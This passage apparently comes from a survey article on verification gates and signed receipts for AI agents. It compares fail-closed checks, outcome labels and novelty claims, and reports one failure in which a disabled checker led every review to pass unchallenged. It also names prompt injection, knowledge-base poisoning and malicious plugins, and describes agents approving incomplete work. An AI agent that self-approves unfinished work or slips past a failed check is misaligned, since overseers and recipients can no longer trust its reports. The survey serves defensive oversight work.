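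The parts also differ in how they treat an unfinished check. If Sauron runs out of time on the last two sections, it marks them "unmet", as it would if they were wrong, and adds its marker for missing evidence. Unless the gate checks for that marker, it will tell the agent to rewrite two good sections. PromptRunnerSDK's developers made this kind of mistake. When they moved some scripts to another directory, every check that used them failed to run, and the program discarded finished work.

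The opposite mistake is worse. The documentation of trusty-review, a code-review program, describes an incident in a related system that used a second model to check each problem a reviewer found. Someone had deactivated the second model, and the software treated every resulting error as proof that the problem wasn't real, so every review ended in approval with no visible sign of trouble. Now trusty-review refuses to start in live mode if its checking model is unavailable. A check at startup wouldn't help the law firm, whose model failed halfway through the job, so the gate needs the same protection for every call.

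The firm also has to check the summary, add the notice and request the pass in that order. The notice includes the result of the checks, so the software can't write it until they finish. The pass must cover both the summary and the notice, because both are in the email. If a lawyer corrects even a comma afterwards, the email needs a new pass.

The records would also need new definitions that specify what evidence shows that an agent opened a contract and that a checker compared a section. PCM has no type of claim for reading a file, and ClaimReceipt's twelve claims concern hotel deals and experiments on them.

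A good engineer could solve these problems for one firm, but earning the client's trust would be harder because the firm would still control the gateway, the gate and the signing keys. The client's signature protects the list but not the log. Even a valid receipt has limits. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) states that accepting its signed evidence does not establish that a workflow was completed or that its content was correct. The client could get better evidence by running the document store itself or having an outside company run it.

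In this case the gate should hold the email and alert a lawyer, who can compare the last two sections or release the summary with this notice:

> The agent opened all 10 contracts. A second model compared 8 of the summary's 10 sections with the contracts. No one compared the sections on contracts 4 and 6.

### Claims to be first

Companies often present these systems as new. Microsoft described its toolkit as the first to address all ten of OWASP's agent risks with deterministic rules, and Amazon presented Greenlight as the first service of its kind. Such claims can be true if the category is narrow enough, but they don't show that the underlying idea is new. Two claims from research papers are specific enough to test against earlier work.

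Afoud and Wu's September 2026 paper has a table of gaps in the literature that includes "No agent has a checker *outside* the loop whose verdict it must obey." The case study of the verification gate, published four months earlier, describes workers that can only propose that a task is complete and a read-only verifier that decides whether to accept the proposal. If that description is accurate, the claim is wrong as worded, but outsiders can't check the description against the code, which is private.

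Afoud and Wu also make a narrower claim, acknowledging that every ingredient of their design has precedents and that only the arrangement is new: a binding verifier for each level of the task, separate free and paid checks, and a memory that only verdicts can change. This claim passes the test, because the case study does not match verifiers to levels.

In March 2026, Ge argued in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* that existing defenses against attacks on agents work on generated text and cannot intercept harmful tool calls. AgentSpec was already intercepting such calls in 2025, when its rules stopped risky code before a coding agent could run it. Ge's review of related work does not discuss AgentSpec.

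Again, a narrower version holds up better. Ge claims that no earlier work handles three kinds of attack in one architecture: instructions hidden in an agent's input, poisoned entries in its knowledge base and malicious plugins. AgentSpec doesn't disprove this, because it is a rule language without Ge's layers for isolating code, limiting agents' credentials and keeping a permanent log. But Ge chose the three attacks, which makes the claim easier to defend.

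Krausz is more careful and compares the draft with three named standards, none of which lets a recipient fully recompute a decision from signed inputs. The general idea is much older. In Necula's 1997 scheme, the receiver also ran its own check before acting. *Proof of Execution* presents its novelty best. It credits earlier work for its individual parts and claims credit for combining them and stating their assumptions.

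Small projects keep announcing the same gap:

- *You Cannot Certify Yourself*, a post from the company Steward and Sync, ranks verification in four tiers, from an agent's own word up to checking every possible case. It reports that the company's architecture rests on 13.8 billion verified cases, but doesn't explain what the cases are.
- *A system cannot certify itself into trust* (2026), a release from June 13, asks for a visible record of failures and unresolved questions. This is close to asking for both refusal and disclosure.
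- Vidanov, in *Shape*, writes that none of the frameworks behind agents "optimize for permission". That is hard to defend now that AgentSpec runs inside LangChain and Amazon sells AgentCore Policy.
- *Five safe actions can create a forbidden world* warns that permitted actions can add up to a leak, which Kaptein and colleagues also showed with their two bank agents.

Many people seem to run into this problem independently, which is decent evidence that it is real. The repetition does little to show that any one of these projects is new.

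### One idea under many names

Earlier work is hard to find because papers use different terms for similar ideas. Someone who searches for "completion gate" could easily miss a paper about "admission control". Even the outcome when a check can't decide or can't run has many names.

| System | What it returns | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Krausz's receipt | `indeterminate` or `not_evaluated` | The action halts |
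| ClaimReceipt | `inconclusive` | The claim gets no approval |
| Sauron | `UNMET`, marked as lacking evidence | The criterion counts as failed |
| prism-verify | A refusal code such as `VERIFIER_UNAVAILABLE` | The caller gets no verdict on the work |
| PromptRunnerSDK | `verifier_fault` | The run halts, but the work doesn't count as failed |
| VReAct | An abstention that names a level | The user gets no answer |

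"Abstaining" can also have opposite effects in different systems. The verifier in *Look Before You Leap* lets the action through when it abstains, whereas VReAct withholds the answer. "Proof-carrying" also has more than one meaning, since Necula's programs carry formal proofs and PCM's messages carry signed records.

Several projects have also invented scales for how far to trust a record. PCM separates an outside gateway's report from the agent's own. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, uses a scale called RAILS that runs from an agent's own report through signatures and outside receipts to cryptographic proof. Under RAILS, an agent's record of a shop's offer shows only that the agent reports having seen it. RAILS does not rank a witness's signature against an outside receipt, so converting its levels to PCM's two categories would lose information.

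Proposals for signed records have quickly come to overlap. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), proposed to the Internet Engineering Task Force in February, covers signed records of agents' conversations. In March, *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposed a signed archive of an agent's session. Krausz's first version followed in June, and by September Krausz was comparing it with two more proposals for records of agents' decisions. Proposals for second-model checks also overlap. Like prism-verify, Nomos' *Multi-Agent Verification* describes a verifier that uses a different model from the one that did the work.

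A shared benchmark would expose some of this duplication, but each team has tested its system on different material. Sauron graded personal-assistant jobs, ClaimReceipt checked hotel deals, PCM received messages between agents and VReAct answered linked questions. Ge tested judge models on 1,081 tool calls, and they stopped 93.0 to 98.5% of the malicious calls in two of the three kinds of attack. These results don't show whether Ge's judges would catch the lies in PCM's messages, or whether PCM is better than prism-verify.

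Krausz's draft shows how useful common tests can be, even on a small scale. An outside developer wrote a checker from the draft's text and ran it on 44 shared test cases. Its results matched the expected ones on 40, and the other four exposed a conflict between the test cases and the draft. Krausz decided to correct the test cases. A common benchmark could test completion gates in a similar way, using recorded jobs, some deliberately incomplete. It should measure how much bad work the gate lets through, how much good work it holds back, and how many gaps the recipient learns about.

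### What a search can miss

A public search can't show that nobody has built a system that combines all three properties, because banks and AI companies may well run such systems privately. The verification gate is private, and outsiders know about it only because its developers published a case study.

Documentation can also differ from code. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* is unusually explicit about this, reporting that on one path through the system the software enforces two protections but not three others. PromptRunnerSDK has a command that finds unused clauses, because a written rule can look active when it isn't. Someone who grades these systems from a list of features could easily overrate them, or could underrate them by missing an undocumented feature.

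The systems also change quickly, so a grade of "not stated" could be out of date within days. Twelve releases of prism-verify came out in under two weeks. Krausz went through four versions between June and October and renamed all four verdicts.

A buyer can test a particular product by giving its agent ten files, three of them unreadable, and asking for a summary of all ten. The test should show whether the agent can approve the incomplete summary, whether anything stops it from being sent, and whether the recipient learns which three files are missing. A second run with the checker switched off would show whether the gate is fail-closed.
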